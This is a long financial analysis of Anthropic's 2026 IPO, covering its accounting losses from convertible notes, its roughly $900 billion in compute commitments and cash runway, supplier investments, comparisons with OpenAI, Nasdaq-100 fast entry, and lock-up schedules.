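| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | –$72.4 billion |
| Revaluation of agreements to sell further notes | –$8.8 billion |
| Interest income | +$1.1 billion |
| Net loss | –$80.7 billion |

The items add up to $80.8 billion because of rounding and smaller entries. Revaluations also made up most of the smaller net loss in the third quarter, $21.9 billion of $23.3 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, including $94 billion from revaluations, and concludes that profit "is still elusive." That conclusion is correct, but the $1.26 billion operating loss is better evidence for it than the $104 billion net loss.

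The notes have a real cost, which falls on the other shareholders. In the example, the company gave up 10 shares for $100 when it could have raised $250 for them by waiting a year. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Amazon's notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. Those shares were worth $136.2 billion at $74, the middle of the proposed price range, and $152.8 billion at the $83 offer price. They equal about a tenth of the roughly 18 billion shares implied by the offer valuation. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already. If so, an investor can ignore the revaluations by counting the shares promised to the noteholders when valuing the company.

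Anthropic's investors recorded the same price rise as a gain. In the second quarter, Amazon wrote up the value of its Anthropic preferred stock, which it holds separately from the notes, by about $50.5 billion, according to its quarterly report as quoted by AllMind.

### What the totals for compute commitments count

The larger worry is the computing bills Anthropic has agreed to pay in the future. Reports on the S-1 gave very different totals for these commitments, partly because the October version left the total blank and journalists added up different sets of contracts themselves. Anthropic supplied its own total in November.

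| Total | Date of filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | October 26 | The 70 percent of seven contracts, worth $630 billion, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $475 billion | October 26 | Purchases of cloud computing only |
| $750 billion | October 26 | Cloud computing plus leases of chips |
| about $800 billion | October 26 | All the compute contracts listed by partner |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
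| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same, updated |

Tully's $441 billion is compatible with the $900.9 billion because it leaves out several contracts and everything that Anthropic could cancel. Almost a third of the November 2 total was for Google's chips and cloud services, including chip leases arranged through the chip designer Broadcom. Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each had deals worth more than $100 billion, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

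Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, about $213.8 billion came from contracts that Anthropic could end or that would begin only if certain conditions were met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion, the closest available figure for what the company owes regardless of demand. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed dollar amount, which none of its totals include.

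The bills run until 2045 but are heaviest in the next few years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the latest filing:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

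Nearly half of the total isn't due for more than four years, and Anthropic would then have to pay an average of only $30 billion a year. It will surely sign more contracts before then. But for someone buying the shares in 2026, the years from 2027 to 2030 matter most.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months is slightly more than the $67.8 billion Anthropic would earn in a full year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It is more than three times the annualized cost of compute in the second quarter. To keep compute at 48 cents per dollar of sales, Anthropic would need about $147 billion in revenue in those twelve months, more than double the third quarter's pace. Some of the money may pay for equipment that lasts for years. Anthropic would then spread that cost over a longer period in its accounts, but it would still pay the cash at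 once.

Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. On September 30 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and in November it raised another $107 billion before fees from its public and private share sales. The total, about $254 billion, is three and a half times the first year's bill.

Herrera and Kahn think the main danger is that Anthropic's supplier contracts require it to pay for much of its reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers are free to leave. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its S-1: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. The $13.8 billion that customers have committed to pay would cover only a fifth of the compute bill, even if it were all due within a year.

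Other businesses face a similar mismatch. Airlines order aircraft years before anyone buys a ticket, but they can estimate passenger numbers much better than Anthropic can estimate demand for AI, and few of them have tripled their capacity in a year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this risk at a New York Times conference in December 2025. If the company reserved too little capacity, he said, customers would go to competitors, and if it reserved too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, which he expected demand to exceed about nine times in ten. The $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter is consistent with such caution. But Anthropic's purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the third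 quarter. Outsiders don't know what revenue the company now places at the 10th percentile, so they can't tell whether the new contracts follow the same rule.

### If growth stopped for a year

A rough calculation shows how much protection the cash provides. It assumes that Anthropic's revenue stays at the third quarter's pace for twelve months and then grows 47 percent a year, as in Morningstar analyst Khan's middle case. The company pays its compute commitments on the average schedule above. Its other costs, excluding share-based pay and donations, stay at about 33 percent of revenue, as in the second quarter. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

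| Year from October | Revenue | Compute commitments | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (no growth) | 67.8 | 70.7 | 22.4 | –25.3 |
| 2027 | 99.7 | 117.2 | 32.9 | –50.4 |
| 2028 | 146.6 | 117.2 | 48.4 | –19.0 |

Over the three years, Anthropic would spend about $95 billion more than it took in, leaving around $159 billion of its $254 billion. It would have a surplus in the fourth year. The worst year would come after growth had resumed, because the bills rise on schedule while revenue is a year behind.

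If revenue never grew again, the shortfalls would use up the money by about the end of 2030. Canceling every contract that allows it could delay this, since cancelable and conditional contracts together make up nearly a quarter of the total. If revenue dropped by half in the first year and other costs fell in proportion, that year's shortfall would be about $48 billion, compared with $25 billion if revenue stayed flat.

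The calculation leaves out interest, tax, new contracts and the $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed amounts. It also assumes that Anthropic could resume growing without buying more compute than it has already reserved. Still, the margin is wide enough that a single bad year would be very unlikely to bankrupt the company. Shareholders would lose money much sooner than creditors, because a year without growth would undermine the forecasts that justify a $1.5 trillion price.

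### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of Anthropic's cash came from companies that will receive it back as payment. Cloud companies provided $15 billion of the May round, or 23 percent. In November, seven suppliers, including the chipmaker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale alongside the IPO. They had agreed to pay the IPO price, so the increase to $83 a share meant they received 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74.

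Critics call such deals circular. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 of a customer's shares, and the customer uses the $10 to buy chips that cost $4 to make. The chipmaker reports $10 of sales and $6 of profit, although the $10 was its own money. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $4 for shares priced at $10. If the stock market values the chipmaker at 25 times its profit, the deal also adds $150 to its market value. Both companies look more successful, although nobody outside them has bought anything. *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet*, an article in the German newspaper FAZ, describes the technology giants as financing one another with dizzying sums.

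Anthropic's May announcement gave critics some support because it reported both investments by suppliers and new purchases from some of the same companies. The purchases included up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, which had just invested $5 billion. Anthropic said close ties with suppliers would help it get enough compute as demand for Claude grew. That is plausible, since it had to pay extra that year for capacity at short notice.

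The suppliers' money inflates demand only if Anthropic needs it to pay them. In the first half of 2026 it did not, because customers' payments exceeded its running costs, including compute, by $3.9 billion. By June Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. So the suppliers' sales to Anthropic up to then mostly reflected real demand from businesses that pay to use Claude.

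The charge will be stronger from now on. If the compute bill exceeds what customers pay, as in the calculation above, Anthropic will have to use investors' money, part of which came from suppliers. The amounts are still fairly small compared with the bill, since the $15 billion and $26 billion together would cover about seven months of the first year's commitments. A more serious problem is that if Anthropic's growth disappoints, suppliers could lose sales and have to write down their Anthropic shares at the same time.

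### OpenAI's larger losses

The claim that AI companies lose more than they make fits OpenAI much better. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so its operating loss of $20.92 billion was larger than its revenue, according to a second Cape Fear Advisors article titled *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. As at Anthropic, much of the difference between the operating loss and the net loss probably came from revaluing investors' claims as the company's valuation rose.

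OpenAI was still losing a lot of money in early 2026. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, which brokers private-company shares, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around minus 122 percent. That is an operating loss of roughly $7 billion in three months.

| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
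|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | | $1.80 |
| Full year 2025 | $1.60 | |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.22 | $0.35 |

OpenAI's net accounting of cloud sales makes its loss per dollar of revenue look larger than it would under Anthropic's method, but this explains little of the gap between the two companies in the first quarter. Anthropic's improvement shows that an AI company can go from very heavy losses to near break-even within a year, but its revenue grew about fourteenfold in that time. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly stopped growing by the fall. At its November annual run rate of about $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion a quarter, roughly what it spent in the first quarter. It would be close to break-even only if its costs had not risen since March, which is unlikely because it was still expanding its computing capacity.

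OpenAI also depends more than Anthropic on companies that are both suppliers and investors. Nearly half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of it. Anthropic could pay its suppliers from sales in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI's 2025 sales covered less than two fifths of its costs, so investors had to fund most of the rest. The argument that supplier investment inflates demand is therefore stronger for OpenAI.

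OpenAI's future bills are also larger. The commitments of more than $1.4 trillion it had announced by February are about 28 times its November run rate. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are about 11 times the run rate Sacra estimated for October.

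## Whether the market had room for such large listings

AI companies need investors' money to keep expanding, and in 2026 it was unclear whether the stock market could supply so much at once. SpaceX sold about $86 billion of shares to the public in June, and Anthropic sold about $94 billion in November, both including the extra shares that underwriters took. If buyers raised that money by selling other shares, the listings could push down prices across the market, even for companies unrelated to AI.

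### Cash in actively managed funds

On May 27, the day before Anthropic announced its funding round, Sen reported for Reuters that large American funds were starting to set cash aside and preparing to sell some holdings to make room for SpaceX and OpenAI. The report relies mainly on a May 22 client note by John Flood of Goldman Sachs, who wrote that US equity mutual funds had increased their cash before each of the four largest IPOs of the past few decades.

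Sen doesn't name any funds that were raising cash or say how much they were raising. The history is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only four cases and funds raise cash for many reasons. Visa's IPO, almost certainly one of the four, took place in March 2008, days after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, when fund managers had good reason to hold cash whether or not they wanted Visa shares.

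Flood's view could be tested against the monthly data on stock funds' cash holdings published by the Investment Company Institute, the American funds' trade association. If Flood was right, cash should have risen as a share of assets in the spring of 2026, dropped after SpaceX's offering in June, and followed a similar pattern around Anthropic's in November. The November figures would be harder to interpret because AI shares were falling, and managers often hold more cash in a falling market. Without that comparison, Flood's note supports only a forecast about 2026.

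Individual investors, as well as funds, could buy the shares. SpaceX reserved about 30 percent of its offering for them, according to *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* (Brown, 2026). Analysts at Deutsche Bank, whom Sen also quotes, pointed to the "huge household cash balances" left over from the pandemic.

### How an index fund makes room for a newcomer

Sen's report treats two kinds of fund together, although they pay for new shares in different ways. Active fund managers choose what to buy and can build up cash for weeks before an offering, so any selling happens before the new shares start trading.

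An index fund copies a published list of shares, such as the S&P 500, in fixed proportions. It holds very little cash, because cash would make its returns differ from the index's. It usually buys a new company's shares only when the company enters the index, and pays for them by selling a little of everything else.

Suppose a company has a market value of $1.5 trillion and a float of 5 percent. Many indexes count only the float, which in this case is worth:

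5% × $1.5 trillion = $75 billion

If the other companies in the index are worth $65 trillion, roughly the size of the S&P 500, the newcomer's share of the index is:

$75 billion ÷ ($65,000 billion + $75 billion) = 0.115%

An index fund with $100 billion must therefore buy $115 million of the new shares, and it raises the money by selling 0.115 percent of each of its other holdings. If it owns $7 billion of Nvidia shares, it sells about $8 million of them. Investors trade billions of dollars of Nvidia shares every day, so that sale would not noticeably affect the price. But every fund that follows the index has to make the same trades at about the same time, and some indexes give a newly listed company more weight than it would get from its float alone.

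### Faster entry to the Nasdaq-100, but not to the S&P 500

Nasdaq, which runs the exchange where SpaceX and Anthropic listed, also publishes the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on that exchange. In February 2026 it proposed letting very large newly listed companies join the index sooner. Nasdaq (2026) adopted the plan in March after a public consultation, but lowered the maximum value at which the index would count a company with a small float from five times the value of that float to three times.

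S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, proposed looser rules of its own on April 30. Sen wrote in May that both indexes were rolling out new rules, but on June 4 S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all the proposed changes to the S&P 500.

| | Nasdaq-100 before May 2026 | Nasdaq-100 since May 2026 | S&P 500 proposal | S&P 500 rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait after an IPO | at least 3 months | 15 trading days for the largest | 6 months | 12 months |
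| Minimum float | 10% | none | none for the largest | 10% |
| Value counted | all listed shares | up to 3 times the float | float | float |
| Profit required | no | no | not for the largest | yes |

A company qualifies for fast entry to the Nasdaq-100 if its market value would place it among the 40 largest members. SpaceX began trading on June 12 and joined on July 7, the day after its fifteenth trading day. Anthropic's fifteenth trading day is December 10, but fast entry would have come too close to the index's annual review, so the company will join with the other changes on December 21 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026).

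Under the new rule, the company in the example counts for three times its $75 billion float, or $225 billion. Nasdaq (2026) estimates that $180 billion of counted value was about 1 percent of the index in March. At that rate, $225 billion would be about 1.25 percent, and a $100 billion fund would have to buy $1.25 billion of the shares, about eleven times as much as in the first example. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion, so together they would buy about $10 billion of the shares, or 13 percent of the float, and sell an equal value of other companies' shares.

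Nasdaq describes the cap as more conservative than its old rule, which is true for companies with a float of between 10 percent and a third, because they used to count in full. But the old rule would have excluded SpaceX, whose float was just under 5 percent, so the change brought forward billions of dollars of buying.

The investment bank JPMorgan estimated these purchases at about $8.5 billion for SpaceX and more than $12 billion for Anthropic, according to Parekh. Inquisitr cites an estimate of about $6 billion for Anthropic, but the higher one looks more likely. Anthropic's publicly sold shares were worth about $136 billion at the close on December 3, so the index can count the company at up to $409 billion. In Nasdaq's illustration, purchases reach $6 billion for a company counted at less than half that $409 billion, with only $600 billion of funds following the index.

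Funds that follow the S&P 500 will wait much longer. Anthropic can't enter the index before November 2027, and a company must also have made a net profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. Analysts at Evercore did not expect SpaceX to make a yearly profit until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026). Anthropic could fail the profit test because its convertible notes turn a rise in its share price into a reported loss.

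S&P Dow Jones Indices did relax the float rule for its total-market indexes, which are meant to cover almost every American company. The change took effect on June 8, four days before SpaceX started trading. Savers with S&P 500 funds can therefore avoid new listings for at least a year, while those with total-market funds may own them within weeks.

### Whether savers have to buy at the top

Parekh compares index funds to geese force-fed to make foie gras, because the funds must buy the shares whatever their price. He also sees a conflict of interest, because an exchange that competes for listings can offer a company quick entry to its own index. SpaceX reportedly made quick entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange.

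Several individual investors raised a related objection in Nasdaq's consultation. They feared that early entry would leave less time for trading to establish a sensible price and would put savers' money into unproven or overvalued companies. Nasdaq noted that their letters were nearly identical, which suggests an organized campaign but does not refute their argument.

Nasdaq replies that companies now list when they are larger and better known, so heavy trading establishes a price quickly. It also argues that an index of the largest companies should add them promptly. It gives an example in which funds buy only 10 percent of the float, in response to the fear that they would need more shares than were available.

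That example shows that the funds can find enough shares, but not that they pay a fair price. Three weeks of trading may not establish a fair price if more than 90 percent of the shares cannot be sold. S&P Dow Jones Indices accepted that waiting to add a large company makes an index less representative, but decided that size alone should not exempt a company from the usual tests.

The possible loss to each saver is small. SpaceX made up about 1 percent of the Nasdaq-100 in early August, according to CNN (2026). If its shares had halved, someone with $10,000 in a fund that follows the index would have lost about $50. The shares peaked above $225 in their first days of trading, weeks before SpaceX entered the index, so index funds did not buy at the highest price.

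Waiting a year to buy would usually have helped, because most very large American IPOs since 2006 were trading below their offer price a year later. But waiting does not guarantee a better price. Tesla joined the S&P 500 only in December 2020, after its shares had risen about eightfold in a year.

Index funds can also pay more because other investors know when they must buy, and may buy first and sell to them at a higher price. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on December 3, which Parekh attributes to the news of its entry into the Nasdaq-100. But Nasdaq announced the entry after the close that day, and the shares then rose only about 2 percent more. Traders may have expected the decision because the rules are public, though the shares had already been rising for days. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported six daily gains in a row.

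### The offerings compared with the whole market

Deutsche Bank's analysts doubted that the new listings would overwhelm the market. They wrote in May that even the largest expected offering equaled "a little over 0.1%" of the S&P 500's value. That matches SpaceX's planned $75 billion if the index was worth about $65 trillion. At that value, the roughly $180 billion that SpaceX and Anthropic eventually raised from the public was less than 0.3% of the index.

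Both companies sold all the shares they offered, and Anthropic increased the price and size of its sale. This supports Deutsche Bank's view, at least for the offerings themselves.

The cash that investors have ready, or could raise without lowering prices much, is a better measure of the room for an offering than the value of the whole market. Most owners of S&P 500 shares have no plans to sell them, so their wealth is not available to spend on a new company. The available cash is harder to measure, but it is far smaller than $65 trillion, so comparing an offering with the whole market may make it look too easy to absorb.

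The 0.1 percent also covers only the shares sold in the IPO. At the offer price, SpaceX as a whole was worth $1.77 trillion, equal to about 2.7 percent of the S&P 500's market value. Most of SpaceX's shares become available later, as lock-ups end. Flood wrote that the newcomers would similarly have a small weight in index funds at first but a larger effect as their floats grew.

Later sales by insiders do not take money out of the stock market the way an IPO does. In an IPO, investors' cash usually goes to the company, which may spend it on computing, whereas an employee who sells shares may use the cash to buy other shares. The price can still fall if many insiders want to sell at once and other investors will buy that many shares only at a discount.

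### SpaceX's staged lock-up

Companies impose lock-ups partly to reassure new buyers that insiders, who know the business best, are not rushing to sell. Most lock-ups end about 180 days after the IPO, and the sudden supply of shares typically pushes the price down, according to Fortune (2026). Some technology companies have therefore released insiders' shares in stages.

SpaceX's lock-up had more stages than most. A Business Insider article quoted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle describes share releases 70 and 90 days after the IPO and larger ones after the second- and third-quarter results. Musk cannot sell his stake of about 42 percent until June 2027. In June, Duprey (2026) estimated in *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* that the float could be 13 times its original size by December 8.

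The first release came on August 6, after the second-quarter results. It allowed ordinary employees and some early investors to sell 911.5 million shares, compared with about 639 million sold in the IPO, according to Reuters' *SpaceX stock climbs as shares available for trading more than double* (2026). The newly available shares were worth about $99 billion at the previous day's closing price, more than SpaceX raised in the IPO.

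SpaceX's shares fell nearly 14 percent on August 5, the day before a lockup release allowed insiders to sell. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the recent fall to investors expecting those sales. On August 6 the shares opened at about $107, according to Roytburg's *How SpaceX’s most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally* (2026), and closed up 6.1 percent at $114.92, according to a later version of the Associated Press report on KIRO 7. By mid-August they were back above the $135 offer price, and SpaceX's market value had risen by roughly $500 billion since the release, according to Vested Finance's *SpaceX passes its first lockup expiry test with a $500 billion rally*.

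The release may have pushed SpaceX's share price down before August 6, even though the shares rose that day. Investors knew it was coming, so those who expected a fall had reason to sell beforehand. Nicolas Owens, a Morningstar analyst whom Brown quotes, thought that much of the earlier slump might have come from such selling. The second-quarter results may also explain part of the drop. Any damage was brief, though, and investors were willing to buy in large quantities. By midday on August 6 they had traded more than $23 billion of SpaceX stock, or very roughly 210 million shares, though this includes sales of shares that were never locked up.

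Some investors may have seen the release as a chance to buy cheaply. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, recommended buying and predicted a price of $300 by mid-2027. Morgan Stanley had earned large fees from the IPO, so Jonas had a conflict of interest.

A lock-up release also leads index funds to buy more shares, but only after Nasdaq counts the newly available shares at its next quarterly review. The investment bank TD Securities estimated that SpaceX's weight in the Nasdaq-100 could rise from about 1 percent to more than 3.5 percent after the September review, CNN reported. If the weight rose by 2.5 percentage points, funds holding $800 billion would buy about $20 billion of SpaceX shares and sell $20 billion of others. That is more than twice the purchases JPMorgan estimated for SpaceX's entry into the index. This later buying is the clearest reason Deutsche Bank's figure may understate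 the effect on other companies.

### Anthropic's lock-up dates

Anthropic also chose a staged lock-up. Morningstar published a schedule that the investment manager Michael Kramer took from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares released, at most |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
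| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Roughly every two weeks after each later earnings report, for about a year | the rest |

The underwriters used their option to buy more shares, which brought the public offering to 1.127 billion shares. That was 8.4 percent of the 13.4 billion shares then outstanding, or about 7 percent if shares from options, stock awards and convertible notes are included. The number of shares available for trading could grow to about 2.75 billion by February 2.

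Kramer argued on November 20 that this supply might keep pushing the price down. The shares then rose sharply, closing at $121.04 on December 3, even though the release dates were public. But only the first release had taken place by then, so the forecast had not been fully tested.

At that closing price, the shares due for release on December 15 are worth about $37 billion, roughly three times what JPMorgan expects index funds to buy six days later. Those shares will probably not raise Anthropic's weight in the Nasdaq-100 until the March review, because Nasdaq does not count future releases.

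The release after the annual results will be a much harder test. At the same price, it would free about $206 billion of shares for sale, more than twice the size of Anthropic's public offering. If insiders sell only a small part, or if the price falls beforehand and then recovers as SpaceX's did, the market will have absorbed the largest release so far. A fall that lasted for months without bad news about the business would suggest too few buyers at the earlier price.

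## Why Anthropic hurried to list and OpenAI waited

The managers and early backers of an AI company know more about its prospects than the public does, so their decision to sell shares or wait is a clue to what they think the shares are worth. Anthropic listed less than six months after submitting its first draft registration statement to the SEC. OpenAI submitted a draft at about the same time but then postponed its listing, although it was losing far more money than Anthropic.

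### Two reasons to sell shares

A company may sell shares because it thinks buyers will pay more than they are worth, which economists call market timing. Suppose a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, each worth $10. It sells 10 new shares at $15 and raises $150. It is then worth $1,150 and has 110 shares:

$1,150 ÷ 110 = $10.45

The old owners gain 45 cents a share without selling anything, and the new owners have overpaid by $4.55 a share.

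The finance professors Malcolm Baker (a different economist from Dean Baker) and Jeffrey Wurgler looked for signs of this in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). For each year from the late 1920s to the late 1990s, they calculated what proportion of the money American companies raised from new securities came from shares rather than bonds. The market tended to do badly after years in which companies favored shares. After the 25 percent of years with the highest proportions, it lost about 6 percent on average over the following year. Investors who expected a loss would have kept their money elsewhere, so Baker and Wurgler concluded that companies had taken advantage of inflated prices.

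Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston disputed this in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005). If companies sell more shares as prices rise and few once the market turns, the heaviest sales will, in hindsight, have come just before the fall, even if no manager saw it coming. Baker and Wurgler, with Ryan Taliaferro, replied in 2006 that this effect was much too small to explain their result.

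Their evidence concerns the whole market, so it is of little use for judging any one company. It isn't a clear warning about 2026 either, because AI companies also borrowed heavily. The Bank of England had counted $450 billion of AI debt by October 1, about two and a half times what SpaceX and Anthropic raised from the public.

The other explanation is that AI companies need more capital than private investors will supply. A company in that position would list even at a disappointing price rather than slow its expansion.

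| | Market timing | Need for capital |
|---|---|---|
| Who lists first | The company whose shares look most overpriced | The company with the largest bills relative to its cash |
| When | While prices are high, or before an expected fall | When private money runs short, even if prices are low |
| If buyers offer more per share | It sells more shares | It can sell fewer shares |
| Existing holders | Sell many of their own shares | Leave most of the selling to the company |

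Heavy selling by existing holders would be good evidence that a company timed its listing to take advantage of a high price, but light selling does not rule this out. As the example shows, existing holders gain from an overpriced sale even if they keep all their shares. They also have a reason not to sell, because buyers may be scared off if they see insiders selling.

### The filings in June and October

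Anthropic announced its confidential draft IPO filing on June 1 and said the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors." OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had recently submitted one too. Neither filing committed the company to a listing, so the week between the announcements does not show which was more eager to list. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company, but the draft would let it go public sooner if that turned out to be best.

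Anthropic moved quickly once its plans were public. It published its S-1 on October 26, without a price range or number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). It proposed a price range on November 10, as soon as the required 15 days had passed, and set the offer price eight days later.

Listing first is an advantage when two companies want money from the same investors, because a fund that limits how much it puts into AI developers may have little room left for OpenAI after buying Anthropic. Two days before the listing, Condon similarly wrote that investors might suddenly decide they owned too much of the sector and refuse the next AI company's shares. But the second company can learn from how investors received the first, and a successful listing may make investors keener to buy its rival.

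Founders' fear of losing control, a common reason for staying private, hardly applied to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. Public shareholders can't outvote either the founders' company or the trust, so the founders could sell a lot of stock without losing control.

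### OpenAI's turn toward 2027

News that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list appeared on June 25. PYMNTS attributes it to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg was repeating an article in The New York Times, so both reports rest on that article. It said that OpenAI's advisers had warned that volatile technology shares could make individual investors less enthusiastic about the offering, and that Altman was pushing the advisers to seek a valuation of $1 trillion. That would be 17 percent more than the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI had raised money in March.

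SpaceX had just shown how volatile a new AI listing could be. Its shares went on sale at $135 in mid-June, rose above $225 within days and then fell back. SpaceX had also reserved an unusually large part of its offering for individual investors, the group that OpenAI's advisers were worried about.

Bloomberg also later reported that OpenAI was considering listing in 2027, possibly after Anthropic, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Dina adds that Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price, and cites CNBC's report that OpenAI had not set a date or met with investors. The delay hurt companies that had counted on an early listing. Shares of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13 percent.

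Holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, which looks like market timing, can't fully explain OpenAI's delay. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, even though OpenAI began seeking private investment that month at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, well above what he had wanted in June. Either OpenAI doubted that the public would pay as much as private investors, or it had a reason other than price to wait.

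OpenAI may have waited partly because of its finances. A listing would have forced it to publish audited results while it was losing billions of dollars a quarter, and investors would have compared them unfavorably with those in Anthropic's S-1. Private investors were frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI had also lowered the annualized revenue it told them to expect by nearly $20 billion within a month.

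### How Anthropic's price fell and then recovered

Investors discussed different valuations for Anthropic in the weeks before it listed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) noted on October 23 that Reuters had reported a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and Bloomberg had reported $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. None of these figures came from the company.

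| Date | Valuation |
|---|---|
| Early October | $2 trillion (talk) |
| Late October | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (talk) |
| Start of November | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion (talk) |
| November 6 | $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion (talk) |
| November 10 | $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion (proposed range) |
| November 18 | $1.5 trillion (offer price) |

The low point followed a crash in technology shares. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4 percent and lost about $2.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026), citing Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. The article calls this the index's largest one-day decline on record. That can be true only in dollars, because the index fell about 12 percent on one day in March 2020. One major investor suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion.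 Others wanted Anthropic to raise less money or postpone the sale, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported that potential investors doubted the company could keep to its November schedule.

Anthropic kept to it and proposed $70 to $78 a share. At the top of that range, the company would be valued 30 percent below the hoped-for $2 trillion, but even at the bottom it would be valued 31 percent higher than in May. In *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (Forlini, 2026), Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital said that heavy spending on compute and slower growth had "given prospective buyers pause."

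Other venture investors thought the low range was deliberate. Darian Shirazi of Gradient told Forlini that companies whose shares fall after an IPO usually suffer months of bad press, so Anthropic was probably leaving room for its shares to rise. Lior Prosor of Deep33 called it a "smart pricing strategy" that would reassure nervous investors while still raising the money Anthropic needed for compute. Both explanations are plausible, but a company could also use them to excuse a disappointing price.

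*Anthropic set to begin trading any moment* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the orders came in, Anthropic raised the price to $83 and the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. It did so even though Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before and Nvidia's shares were dragging down the market.

The larger sale is evidence of market timing. At $74, the middle of the range, 825 million shares would have raised about $61 billion. At $83, 736 million shares would have raised the same amount. If Anthropic had needed only a fixed amount of cash, it could have sold fewer shares and left its existing owners with more of the company. Instead, it sold 19 percent more shares than planned and raised about $81 billion. The underwriters then exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

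This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic's need for cash was not fixed. It had about $900 billion of compute commitments, so it could use almost any amount. Mowshowitz expected the company to need even more compute than it had already ordered. He took the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless its AI systems began to improve themselves.

### The reasons for not waiting

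Condon gave several reasons to sell shares in a bad month. Borrowing had become more expensive, partly because lenders feared that AI companies had taken on too much debt without a clear path to profit. Anthropic owed $6.2 billion, a small amount for a company of its size. It might have borrowed more, but most of its customers can cut their spending at short notice, and lenders prefer steadier income. Shares suit such a business better because shareholders cannot demand repayment after a bad year.

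Anthropic also had a political reason to hurry. Voters in Texas and Georgia, which had offered incentives for data centers, elected Democratic governors who promised to stop new construction. Newly elected Democrats in Congress added their support to a proposed national moratorium. The winners would not take office until January, so a November sale came before any new restrictions. But investors had already heard the promises, and the fall in technology shares suggests they had priced in at least part of the risk.

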